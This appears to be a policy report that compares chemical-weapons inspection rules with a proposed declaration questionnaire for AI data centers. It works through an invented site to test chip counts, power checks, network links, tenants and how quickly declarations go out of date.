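The state declares whether each Schedule 2 plant is dedicated to the listed chemicals or multipurpose, and how much of each chemical it can produce. At least 60 days before each year begins, the state also declares how much the site expects to make, process or consume, when, and for what purpose. It must declare any additional activity planned later at least five days before that activity begins. Within 90 days after the year ends, the state reports the actual quantities. The same deadlines apply to Schedule 3.

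Suppose a company expects to make a Schedule 2 chemical in March, and the state declares this the previous autumn. In June, a customer orders a different Schedule 2 chemical in a quantity above the declaration threshold, and production is due to start on the 20th. The state must declare the new work by 15 June, so the company must tell its government before then. If the March production never happens, the five-day rule does not apply, because it covers only additions. The OPCW would learn of the cancellation from the following year's report.

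Five days' notice helps keep the record complete, but it is not much use for catching a short production run. Inspectors can compare the declared plans with the company's batch records months later, whether or not they saw the product being made. To be there when production began, the OPCW would have at most three days to choose the site and assemble a team, because it must give 48 hours' notice before arriving at a Schedule 2 site.

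For a Schedule 1 facility, the state first submits a declaration with a detailed technical description, which for the small-scale facility includes an equipment inventory and diagrams. It must then give at least 180 days' notice of planned changes related to that declaration, and it forecasts the facility's production at least 90 days before each year begins. The 180-day notice is tolerable because few commercial products depend on these facilities, but it would be a heavy burden on a factory that changes its equipment for every large order.

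The Convention has two other ways to keep declarations valid while production varies. Schedule 3 producers report output in broad ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes, so a plant could go from 300 to 900 tonnes without changing its declared range. A Schedule 2 site remains open to inspection if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years. If a plant exceeds the threshold in 2026 and then stops production, inspectors can still come until the end of 2029. Its facility agreement normally lasts until then too, so a pause between orders does not end it.

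These rules depend on governments filing on time. By the end of 2024, 88 states had declared facilities or activities for 2023, and 68 of them (77%) had met the deadline, according to OPCW (2025). That is mediocre for a form due at the same time every year. The figure does not show how late the others were or how well states comply with the five-day rule.

Studies of what inspectors find difficult at multipurpose batch plants appear to be rare, but the British guide describes the discrepancies they find at chemical sites in general. Minor discrepancies are common, especially on first inspections and at ordinary chemical plants. They often involve the site's name, address or owner, the number of plants or the range of production. More serious ones, such as an undeclared plant or a badly wrong quantity, are relatively few. An "uncertainty", meaning that inspectors could not complete the mass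 balance or did not get enough access, is very rare.

Companies get the owner and address wrong, although these should be the easiest answers on the form. The person who fills in the declaration may not know that the company has sold the site or changed its name. Multipurpose plants probably have more trouble with the mass balance, because inspectors must follow a chemical through many separate batches.

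### What the models saved, and what happens without an agreement

Public figures on how many facility agreements are in force, how long they took to negotiate and how many were waived do not appear to be readily available, so it is impossible to calculate how much negotiating time the model agreements saved. Their structure suggests that negotiators did not have to argue again about liability, disputes, costs or the status of attachments. They still had to agree on access, records and sampling points, which are the hardest questions at a plant with trade secrets.

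The model agreements also took time to write. The Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, so its original members had until late October to conclude agreements for existing Schedule 1 facilities "based on a model agreement". They adopted that model on 20 November 1998, almost 13 months after the deadline. It would have been better to finish the standard text before the treaty took effect.

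Many inspections take place without a facility agreement. In 2023 the OPCW inspected 196 industrial facilities: 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2 sites, 8 Schedule 3 sites and 128 other chemical plants. The Schedule 3 sites and other chemical plants, which accounted for 136 of the inspections (69%), have an agreement only if the state has asked for one. Some states may have asked, but guidance from India's national authority, NACWC, refers to "the facility agreement (if any)", which suggests that a site without one is not unusual.

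These inspections work because the Convention provides default rules. At a Schedule 2 site without an agreement, the general rules on managed access apply to areas outside the declared plants. At a Schedule 3 site, inspectors and the state agree during the visit how far the team may go beyond the declared plant, and inspectors see records only if both sides think it would help. The Schedule 3 rules give the state more control, but inspectors also have less to check. They have 24 hours to confirm that the site has no Schedule 1 chemicals and that its activities match its declaration.

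Infrequent inspections are another reason to do without an agreement. Each year, a state with *N* declared Schedule 3 and other chemical sites can receive at most 3 + 0.05*N* inspections of them, or 20, whichever is lower. With 400 sites the limit is 20, so the average site would wait at least 20 years between inspections, and any agreement would probably be out of date by the second inspection. British Schedule 2 sites have had an inspection every three or four years on average, so a written record of the arrangements is more worthwhile there.

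British experience also suggests that inspectors can manage with default rules if the government cooperates. Britain receives about ten inspections a year, and its government describes most of them as free of incidents or unresolved issues. However, the government is judging its own performance, and Britain is an easy case. The hardest test would be a challenge inspection, which one member can request at any site in another member's territory, declared or not, with 12 hours' notice. According to the British guide, no state has ever requested one.

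A facility agreement is most valuable where inspectors return regularly or leave instruments and sealed documents on site, because both sides need to know who may touch those items. For a one-day visit to an ordinary factory, the default rules and the threat of a bad report seem to be enough. If a company withholds records or access, inspectors can record an uncertainty, which suggests to every member state that the country may be violating the Convention. In Britain, the company can also be prosecuted.

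## What a design questionnaire for a compute cluster would ask

No complete design questionnaire for an AI data center appears to exist, but governments have written several forms that cover parts of one. Most deal with either the companies or the building. A questionnaire that inspectors could use would have to cover both, as well as which chips can work together and who uses them.

### Forms that exist or were tried

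The longest list of questions comes from American export control. In October 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the Data Center Validated End-User program, which let an approved data center abroad receive advanced American chips without a license for each shipment. The application form, BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, has seven questions for all applicants and eleven more for data centers.

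Applicants name their owners and subsidiaries, give every address where they will use the chips, and agree to on-site reviews by American officials. Data center operators also describe their network, their security, the rules for staff access, and any ties to the governments or armed forces of certain countries, including China. Applicants for approval in a single country list their current and potential customers and explain how they would show that the chips have not left that country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. One good question is how much computing power each end use requires, because an operator who orders 50,000 chips for a service that needs 5,000 would have to explain the difference.

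The form does not cover floor plans, electricity supply or cooling. BIS was deciding whether to trust a customer, so it had less need for a description that inspectors could check room by room.

The program has since ended. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 expanded it, but in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, concluded that the announcement was a rule that BIS had to submit to Congress. The application form was still in the federal regulations in June 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, then formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Two law firm publications, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced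 AI Chips* (2026), report that the data center program ended with it.

The November rule focuses on a data center's customers. An exporter needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center that gives companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The exporter must obtain the data center's own checks on who owns or controls its customers. If the data center can't or won't provide them, BIS presumes the exporter knew of a prohibited use.

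The rule also applies to operators that already have the chips. If an operator starts renting enough capacity to a restricted company, BIS treats this as a transfer that needs a license, even though no chip has moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the law gives BIS all of this power, since BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service.

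Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a draft that would have gone further, which the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026. Orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have received quick approval. Buyers of medium-sized clusters would have had to disclose their business activities and how they used the equipment, and to allow American inspectors on site. Clusters of 200,000 chips or more would probably have required talks between governments. A questionnaire could sensibly keep the idea of asking more questions about larger clusters. The best-known condition on licenses for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly required the country to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar it spent on AI infrastructure at home, which would give an inspector no information about a building.

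The United States also tried to register large domestic clusters. According to Ansari (2026), *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Executive Order 14110 covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. In September 2024 BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports and raising the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second. The order's revocation in January 2025 removed the basis for the proposal, which apparently never became a final rule. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting is administratively workable, but adds that nobody tested whether it would be accurate when a company had something to hide.

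Under a 2024 European Union regulation, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report each year on their floor area, power, energy and water use, server and storage capacity, and data traffic. The form's purpose is energy efficiency, so operators don't list AI chips or tenants on it.

Krawec's hardware inventory report would provide the details about equipment. Companies would list their chips, ordinary processors, circuit boards, memory, storage units, networking hardware and cooling systems, and file the list confidentially with a central authority. Krawec expects confidentiality to make developers more willing to take part.

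Her rating is low because no authority exists to demand the report. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since the United States already requires foreign data centers to provide information as a condition of buying chips. However, this method does not work for a Chinese data center with Chinese chips, and it gives other countries no information about American sites. Her report also falls short as a site description. It lists switches but not which racks they connect, and she mostly expects the model developer to file it. The cluster operator would be a better choice, because a developer that rents one hall may know little about the cooling system.

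### An invented site as first declared

Suppose a site has four halls with a total of 1,390 racks. Each rack is an Nvidia GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 AI chips, so the site has 100,080 chips. One company owns the land, the halls and the power equipment, and another operates the clusters. Tenants 1 and 2 develop AI models. Tenant 3 is a cloud company that rents computing power to its own customers. The racks' performance and power are close to Nvidia's published figures, and everything else is made up.

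| Field | Answer on the first declaration |
|---|---|
| Site and legal roles | Address, building owner, cluster operator and three tenants, with a contact at each company |
| Buildings and rooms | Halls A, B and C with 350 racks each and Hall D with 340; a power building; an office building |
| Power and cooling | 250 MW grid connection; expected peak of 220 MW; liquid cooling for the racks; backup generators |
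| Chips | 100,080 GB200 chips, with serial numbers in a separate inventory |
| Links between chips | One network for Halls A and B, one for Hall C and one for Hall D; 400 gigabits per second per chip between racks |
| Outside connections | Two fiber routes with a total of 1.6 terabits per second |
| Storage | 200 petabytes, divided by tenant |
| Security | Summary of access rules for inspectors; full plan available on site |
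| Tenants | Tenant 1 in Halls A and B, Tenant 2 in Hall C, Tenant 3 in Hall D |

Chip serial numbers belong in a separate inventory, so that staff can replace a broken chip without making the site description wrong. A reactor's fuel stock stays out of its design questionnaire for the same reason.

### Owners, buildings and hidden rooms

Inspectors need to know who holds each legal role so they can tell whom to ask and who is responsible for a false answer. They can check the names against company registers, land records and leases, but these records would not reveal an owner who hides behind a front company. Each company should sign only for the answers it can know.

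The buildings field should list every room that could hold racks, including empty ones. Inspectors would compare the drawings with their own measurements on site. If a hall is 120 meters long on the outside but the rooms and walls on the drawing add up to 108, the operator would have to explain the other 12. Satellite images can confirm the outline of the buildings and show outdoor transformers, generators and cooling equipment, but they cannot show whether a room contains AI chips.

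Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centers at other addresses as a separate problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret buildings, which may be difficult to find. A chip inventory helps with this tracking. If a manufacturer has sold a country 500,000 chips and the country's declared sites contain 430,000, someone has to account for the remaining 70,000, which may be in small offices, warehouses or an undeclared hall.

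### Counting the chips

The number and type of chips determine how much a site can compute. The form first has to define a chip, much as the reactor form requires operators to say which unit of fuel they count. Otherwise, a company could double or halve its declared count without changing its hardware. Each GB200 chip, for example, consists of two large pieces of silicon in one package. In 2025 Nvidia announced a future rack with 72 packages as the NVL144 because it had decided to count the pieces, but it later went back to using 72 in the name.

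Inspectors don't need to read every serial number. Suppose 14 of the 1,390 racks, about 1%, are missing or contain something else. Inspectors who check *n* racks at random will miss all 14 with a probability of roughly

*(1 − n/1,390)¹⁴*

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they must check about 267 racks. At ten minutes per rack, that is 45 hours of work, or about two days for a team of three. This is manageable, but the sample includes only declared racks, so it would never include a fifteenth rack behind a false wall.

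Someone could move a label from one machine to another, so a signed reply from the chip would be better evidence. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 already has built-in secret keys that it can use to sign reports about itself. An inspector could send the chip a random number and check the signature on the answer. Trusted servers could also time the reply to calculate the chip's maximum distance from them, since no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, which is cheap compared with repeated visits to many sites. But the method fails if someone extracts a chip's key, because another device could then answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart regard key extraction as the main security problem.

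### Computing capacity and the electricity meter

A site's peak capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the number of operations each can perform per second. A GB200 chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training.

| Part of the site | Racks | Chips | Peak operations per second (16-bit) | Rack power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halls A and B (Tenant 1) | 700 | 50,400 | 1.26 × 10²⁰ | 84.0 MW |
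| Hall C (Tenant 2) | 350 | 25,200 | 0.63 × 10²⁰ | 42.0 MW |
| Hall D (Tenant 3) | 340 | 24,480 | 0.61 × 10²⁰ | 40.8 MW |
| Whole site | 1,390 | 100,080 | 2.50 × 10²⁰ | 166.8 MW |

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Even Hall D, which houses the smallest tenant, would perform that many operations in less than five days at 40% of its peak, a plausible rate for training.

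Power provides an independent check. Each rack draws about 120 kilowatts, which gives the 166.8 megawatts in the table. Switches, storage and ordinary servers might add 10%, for a total of 183.5 megawatts. Cooling and electrical losses might add another 20%, which brings the site to the declared 220 megawatts. One more rack would need about 0.16 megawatts, including its share of the other equipment, cooling and losses.

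The declared grid connection is 250 megawatts, so the site has 30 megawatts to spare, enough for another 190 racks, or about 13,600 chips. The operator may have an innocent reason for the spare capacity, such as a safety margin or a planned extension, but inspectors should ask about it and look at where those racks would go.

A power meter is more likely than a site visit to reveal a hidden room. A secret room with 100 racks would draw about 16 megawatts, so if the declared halls were running at full power, the grid meter would read 236 megawatts instead of 220. The operator could hide the extra draw by slowing the declared racks while the secret ones were running, or by powering the secret room from its own generators. Inspectors would therefore want separate power readings for each hall, records of how busy its chips were, and records of fuel deliveries for the generators.

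Cooling gives them a further check, because nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat:

*heat removed = coolant flow × heat capacity × temperature rise*

If water removes the 42 megawatts of heat from the racks in Hall C and warms by 10°C, about 1,000 liters must flow through the hall every second. A flow of 1,250 liters per second with the same temperature rise would mean the cooling system was removing about 52 megawatts, 10 more than the declared racks produce.

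These measurements work best for large discrepancies. A 5% error in the power estimate is 11 megawatts, enough to power roughly 5,000 chips. Training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to a figure Ansari quotes. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, a little more than one rack uses at this site, and nobody would notice it on the main meter.

Estimating computing capacity from metered power also requires a correct entry in the chip field. The same 167 megawatts could run about 130,000 older H100 chips, with only half the computing capacity. Climate simulations and financial models can also look similar to AI training on a power meter, and Ansari notes that no published study reports how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

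Chip counts and power use are probably the best pair of answers on the questionnaire, because a company that falsifies one must also falsify the other. Malaysia may soon collect both. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

### Links, outside lines and storage

The same chips can form one large cluster or several small ones, so the operator has to say which racks share a fast network. At the invented site, these connections determine who exceeds the old American threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. Tenant 1 exceeds it with 1.26 × 10²⁰, while Tenants 2 and 3 are well below. If the operator joined Halls C and D with fast cables, without moving any chips, they would form a cluster of 1.24 × 10²⁰ and cross the threshold.

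The threshold must also specify a number format. The chips are twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and all three tenants would exceed the threshold if it were measured at the 8-bit speed. The American TPP measure solves this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits. A GB200 chip therefore scores about 40,000 in either format.

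To check the links, inspectors would compare the cable drawings with the switches, trace a sample of cables, and ask to see the switch settings. They could also ask an operator to send test traffic from Hall B to Hall C and confirm that it doesn't arrive. The result would be valid only for that day, since staff could change the settings later.

A site may also work with other sites. The November export rule counts "linked data centers" as one if, in Katten's summary, they share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. The questionnaire should therefore cover every cable that leaves the property, including its capacity and destination. Telecom contracts and the points where fiber enters the building are good evidence of these connections, and inspectors could install a meter that records the volume of traffic without reading its contents.

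The site's 100,080 chips have a combined bandwidth of 40 million gigabits per second between racks, about 25,000 times the capacity of its two outside fiber routes. This gap used to make training across several sites unattractive, but Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Slow outside lines are therefore weaker evidence than before that a site isn't training jointly with others. The declared lines are also fast enough for a thief to copy out a model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, in ten seconds.

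Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the links themselves as part of an agreement. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but only a very slow one to the outside. It could answer users' questions, which requires sending little data, but could not efficiently join a large training run. If states adopted such limits, the links field, which now mainly helps inspectors decide where to look, would become the most important one on the form.

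Storage is probably the least informative field. Inspectors can count the drives and compare the total with purchase records, but 200 petabytes could hold thousands of saved copies of a large model or a great many videos, and inspectors couldn't tell which if the data were encrypted. The field's one practical use is to support some proposed checks that rerun part of a declared training job to see whether the result matches. These checks require the tenant to have kept copies from the original run, so the questionnaire could record where each tenant keeps them and for how long.

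### Who uses which part

The tenant field connects the hardware to the companies that might be breaking a rule. For each tenant, the operator gives the number of chips it can use, the halls those chips are in, the dates of the lease, and whether the tenant may rent capacity to others. Leases and bills can confirm most of this. Ansari points out that cloud providers already record the type of chips, the hours of use and the network layout for commercial reasons, so the operator would have to collect little new information.

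Tenant 3 is the difficult case because its 340 racks may serve hundreds of customers, some of whom stay for only an afternoon. Under the November rule, even a small customer can matter. The rule's limit of 12 million TPP equals 300 GB200 chips, so a restricted company that rented five full racks would exceed it. The whole site has more than 300 times that capacity.

The questionnaire could require Tenant 3 to describe how it checks customers' identities and to name only those who can use more than an agreed number of chips. The other customers should be listed only in Tenant 3's own records. A dishonest customer could stay below the threshold by renting from several providers, and a front company could pass the identity check. Tenants also choose how to describe their work, so Tenants 1 and 2 could both truthfully answer "model training" even if one of them was training a model that an agreement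 prohibited.

### What outsiders could learn from the form

Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They are most concerned about models, data and code. This questionnaire covers none of these, so a completed form is much less sensitive than checks on what the chips compute.

The completed form would still be valuable to rivals and attackers. A rival could use the chip count and the links to estimate how large a model Tenant 1 can train and how soon. A competitor could use Tenant 3's share to work out how much spare capacity that tenant has to sell. An attacker would be more interested in the cable routes, the cooling controls, the make of the switches and the guards' schedule. An inspectorate's records would be more dangerous than a single company's in one respect, because the inspectorate would have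 a map of the world's AI infrastructure if it kept the forms for every large site.

Some answers are hardly secret. Anyone with satellite images can find a 220-megawatt data center, and the 2024 American program would have published the name and location of each approved site, according to BIS. Other answers could stay on the premises, as INFCIRC/153 allows for sensitive nuclear designs. A reasonable division for the invented site would be:

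- filed with the inspectorate: the address, legal roles, building outlines, power and cooling capacity, chip totals by hall, the number of separate networks, and each tenant's share;
- available only on site: room-by-room drawings, cable plans, switch settings, serial numbers, the security plan and the names of Tenant 3's large customers.

Examining the second group on the premises would be enough, provided inspectors can return at short notice. The first group would have to be sent to the inspectorate's headquarters, where staff need chip totals and power figures to check them against sales records and plan visits.

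If serial numbers stay on site, the inspectorate would have only totals for the national chip count described earlier, and could not tell whether two sites had declared the same chips. It could ask sites to submit the serial numbers in a scrambled form that reveals matches but not the originals. Serial numbers follow patterns that an attacker could guess, so the scrambling would need a secret key, and the parties would have to agree on who holds it.

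Documents that stay on site need protection against substitution. Nuclear inspectors may mark papers they have read. For digital plans, the operator could give the inspectorate a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that would change if anyone altered even one cable on the plan. Inspectors would recompute the hash at the next visit. A match would prove that the plan had not changed, but they would still have to open some cabinets to check that it was accurate to begin with.

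Objections to disclosure also depend on who else has to disclose. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai criticized the American draft of early 2026 for imposing "a largely one-way transparency requirement", since foreign buyers would have revealed sensitive commercial information to the United States and received none in return. That criticism is fair for an export license, but under an international agreement American companies would have to fill in the same form. They would probably raise many of the same objections.

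## How often data centers change, and whether a site-specific agreement can keep up

A questionnaire describes a data center on one day, and some of its answers go out of date much faster than others. The building's layout may not change for years, but operators can use software to reassign thousands of chips to a different workload in minutes.

### Buildings, power and new chips

Buildings change most slowly. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks large AI sites through satellite images and permits. It puts the time from construction to operation at between just over a year and about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Large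 sites also open in stages. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI expects the first phase of Hyperion, a Meta site, to start in January 2028 but has no clear date for its completion.

Builders' announced dates are a poor basis for a declaration. In October 2024 Khazna promised that its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, although a satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. Khazna's new date for the first phase was December 2026, more than a year after the original date for the whole site.

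A data center's power supply can change faster than its building. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, its data center in Memphis, Tennessee. An aerial photograph from spring 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

A new generation of chips arrives roughly every two years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) lists the H100 as Nvidia's best data center chip of 2022 and the B200 as its best of 2024. By January 2026, the newer B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the H100 brought in less than 10%, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

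Operators may keep their old chips. Goedecke cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia made from 2020 to 2024. Amazon has an interest in making its hardware look durable, but the opposing claim, that chips last only one to three years, comes from an unnamed Google engineer. If Amazon is right, many sites will end up with several generations of chips, and the total number of chips will become a less accurate measure of a site's computing power.

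### Colossus 1 in its first two years

Expansions and changes of tenant can take less time than the notice periods in the nuclear rules. xAI said it built Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux factory in 122 days, after others had told it to expect 24 months, according to BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investor presentation. xAI said it then doubled the site to 200,000 chips in another 92 days. Epoch AI, which measures the site by computing capacity, puts the same doubling at 168 days, between September 2024 and February 2025. Both figures are shorter than the 180-day notice period in the nuclear rules.

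If the arrival of the chips were treated like the first delivery of nuclear material, Code 3.1's 180-day deadline would have required xAI to describe the finished data center at least 58 days before starting to build it. Going by BOND's dates, the American notice rule for modifications would have required the company to announce the addition of the second 100,000 chips in early March 2024, before construction of the original site began at the end of April.

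Colossus was unusually fast because the building already existed, but the last stage of construction is short at ordinary sites too. Epoch AI assumes that the interior work, racks and network take 150 days from a finished roof to first operation. On that assumption, a declaration filed 180 days before startup would describe a building whose roof was incomplete. Six months before operation is a reasonable deadline for declaring the decision to build, which is usually made well over a year before operation, but it is too early for an accurate account of what is inside.

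On 6 May 2026 SpaceX, which by then owned Colossus 1, announced that it was leasing all of it to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic was to get 300 megawatts of capacity and more than 220,000 chips within a month, according to CNA's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX data center deal*. SpaceX had moved its own training to a second site, Colossus 2.

The reasons were apparently technical as well as commercial. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* (Tom's Hardware) adds that Anthropic would use the site for inference (running finished models for customers) rather than training.

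The contract runs through May 2029, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX stock market filing that Willison (2026) quotes. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) adds up the payments over the full term. A three-year lease worth that much may prove stable, but an inspectorate would still have to be ready for the tenant to change on 90 days' notice.

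In less than two years, Colossus 1 doubled in size and acquired a new owner on paper, a new main user and a different kind of work, while its address stayed the same. Naming Anthropic as the tenant would be an incomplete answer, because the filing covers capacity at both Colossus sites, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* lists Google as another SpaceX customer.

### Failed chips

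The best-known failure data comes from Meta's training of Llama 3. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) notes that Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100 chips. Lockwood reports another 47 planned interruptions, for example for software updates. In *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, Shilov calculated a failure rate of about 9% a year from the 220 interruptions that Meta attributed to the chips and their memory. At the invented site, that rate would mean 9,000 failures a year, or about 25 a day.

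This rate counts interrupted jobs, not discarded chips, and the same chip can interrupt a job repeatedly. *Leto* (2026) reports that 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance needed only a restart on the same hardware. In a smaller study with 256 chips, the share was 73%. If those shares applied to the invented site's 25 daily failures, technicians would have to reset, repair or replace something for between 7 and 19 of them.

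Newer figures for all interruptions, whatever the cause, vary a good deal:

| Source of the rate | Cluster | Interruptions per day, scaled to 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 training | 16,384 H100 chips | 47 |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 B200 chips | 61 |
| Meta, 2026, measured | About 32,000 chips | 29 |
| Meta, 2026, estimate for a larger cluster | 100,000 chips | 80 |

The second row is based on only 17 failures in 55 days. The last two rows come from Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, and the third assumes eight chips per server. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions they measured, and memory was the most common source. They also traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven machines, so interruptions can greatly outnumber broken parts.

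Some published rates are much higher. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failures of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, many of which the vendor had to repair. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of chips whose daily failure rate fell from 2% to 0.1% as engineers fixed recurring faults. The engineers also kept machines with a history of faults out of large training runs, so a machine can work in its declared rack without belonging to the cluster that the operator declared.

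### Links, switches and jobs

Network links fail too. Each month, Alibaba loses 0.057% of the links between its servers and the nearest switch, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). With one such link per chip, the invented site would lose 57 a month. *MCCL* (2026) assumes for illustration that each link lasts five years on average, in which case a cluster of 100,000 chips has its first failure within half an hour. That would be about 55 failures a day. Alibaba's figure is the better guide because it comes from production, though it covers only one company's network.

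Replacing a broken cable restores the declared layout, but deliberately changing the layout can make the declaration inaccurate. Until recently, operators usually had to move cables to make such a change. Optical circuit switches let them do it with software instead. These switches use tiny movable mirrors to steer light from one fiber into another. When software tilts a mirror, a rack's direct connection switches from one group of racks to another in a fraction of a second. Google uses such switches in clusters of its own AI chips.

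If the invented site had an optical switch between Halls C and D, the operator could join them into one cluster above the old American threshold, then separate them again before inspectors reached the halls. Every cable would still match the plan. The switch's settings and logs would show the change, but the operator controls both. Measuring the traffic would help, although an unexpectedly slow connection is weak evidence on its own because congestion can also cause one. *MCCL* cites evidence that slowdowns from congestion last 72 minutes on average.

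A cluster can also span several buildings, and Salpekar and colleagues write that a training cluster of more than 100,000 chips inevitably does. Signals between buildings take about 30 times as long as signals within a rack, so Meta keeps each copy of the model inside one building or zone and sends only the less urgent exchanges between buildings or zones. A site agreement that treats each building separately could therefore miss the largest job in progress.

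The division of chips among jobs changes fastest. When a job on nearly 100,000 chips fails, Meta's system takes up to five minutes to return all the chips to a common pool and assign them again. It then sets up the connections and loads the model, which brings the whole restart to as much as ten minutes. Starting a completely different job should take roughly as long. These times show how quickly operators can divide a cluster in a new way, but there is little public data on how often commercial operators do so.

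### The invented site in 2027

Suppose the site has a fairly ordinary year. On 1 February the cluster operator decides to build Hall E, with 150 racks. Work begins on 1 March, and the racks start running on 1 September. The expected peak rises to 244 megawatts, just within the 250-megawatt grid connection. Tenant 2 leaves Hall C after 90 days' notice, and Tenant 4 moves in on 1 July. On 1 August the operator joins Halls C and D for a job that needs both, and ten days later separates them. In November it replaces 50 racks in Hall B with newer ones. Throughout the year, chips and links fail at the rates given above.

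The table counts the notices that nuclear or chemical rules would require for these events. In the nuclear column, replaced chips count as stock and the other physical changes as significant. The chemical column follows the five-day rule and the annual reports for Schedule 2 sites.

| Event | Times in the year | Nuclear notices | Chemical notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall E | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Newer racks in Hall B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
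| Halls C and D joined, then separated | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| New tenant in Hall C | 1 | Included in a monthly report | 1 |
| Failed chips | Up to 9,000 | 12 monthly reports | 0 |
| Failed links | About 680 | 0 | 0 |
| Annual forecast and report | – | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 20 | 6 |

A company that runs 100,000 chips could easily file twenty documents a year. If negotiators treated each replaced chip as a design change, the company would have to file 9,000 more each year, and inspectors would soon stop reading them.

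The deadlines are harder to meet than you would expect from the totals. With 180 days' notice, the operator would have had to announce Hall E by 2 September 2026, five months before deciding to build it, and the ten-day job by 2 February. The chemical rule's five-day notice works better for that job, since it would be due on 27 July, but five days is still too long for Tenant 3's shortest rentals.

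### An outdated declaration

A declaration can fail simply because the site has changed since it was made. Under the nuclear timetable, the state reports June's stock changes by the end of July. Just before that report arrives, the inspectorate's records could be missing 60 days of replacements. If every failure led to a new chip, about 1,500 serial numbers would be wrong. If the replacements were scattered at random, they would affect roughly two-thirds of the racks.

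Inspectors could still notice a missing rack, because 72 chips would be absent at once. But a patient operator could exploit the small errors by replacing one working chip in each of the 1,390 original racks with a broken one. This would yield enough working chips to fill 19 racks, and each broken chip would look like an ordinary fault awaiting repair.

Outside estimates alone cannot keep the description current. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts, while another Epoch AI page gives 1,246. The difference of about 300 megawatts is larger than the invented site's peak. Updates may explain it, but an inspectorate would need to know which figure was right on the day of its visit.

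### An agreement that lags behind the site

The inspection terms can also be out of date even when the declaration is accurate. Suppose the operator reports Hall E on time, but the agreement lists only Halls A to D for meters and routine visits. From 1 September, inspectors would know what was in Hall E but have no routine right to look at it, and the agreed terms would not cover 150 of the site's 1,540 racks.

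An operator can't update a site-specific agreement by filing another form, because both sides have to agree to the change. The European Commission took 443 days to send Britain's nuclear arrangements for approval. The record for computing capacity at a single AI site has been doubling every seven months, so it would have grown about fourfold in that time. Under the chemical model, most attachments can change after four weeks, which is much faster but still longer than the ten days the joined cluster lasted in August.

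Nuclear inspectors have wider access until the state agrees to a facility attachment. If an AI agreement had no similar default, the company would benefit for as long as a new data hall stayed outside the terms.

### When someone else controls the chips

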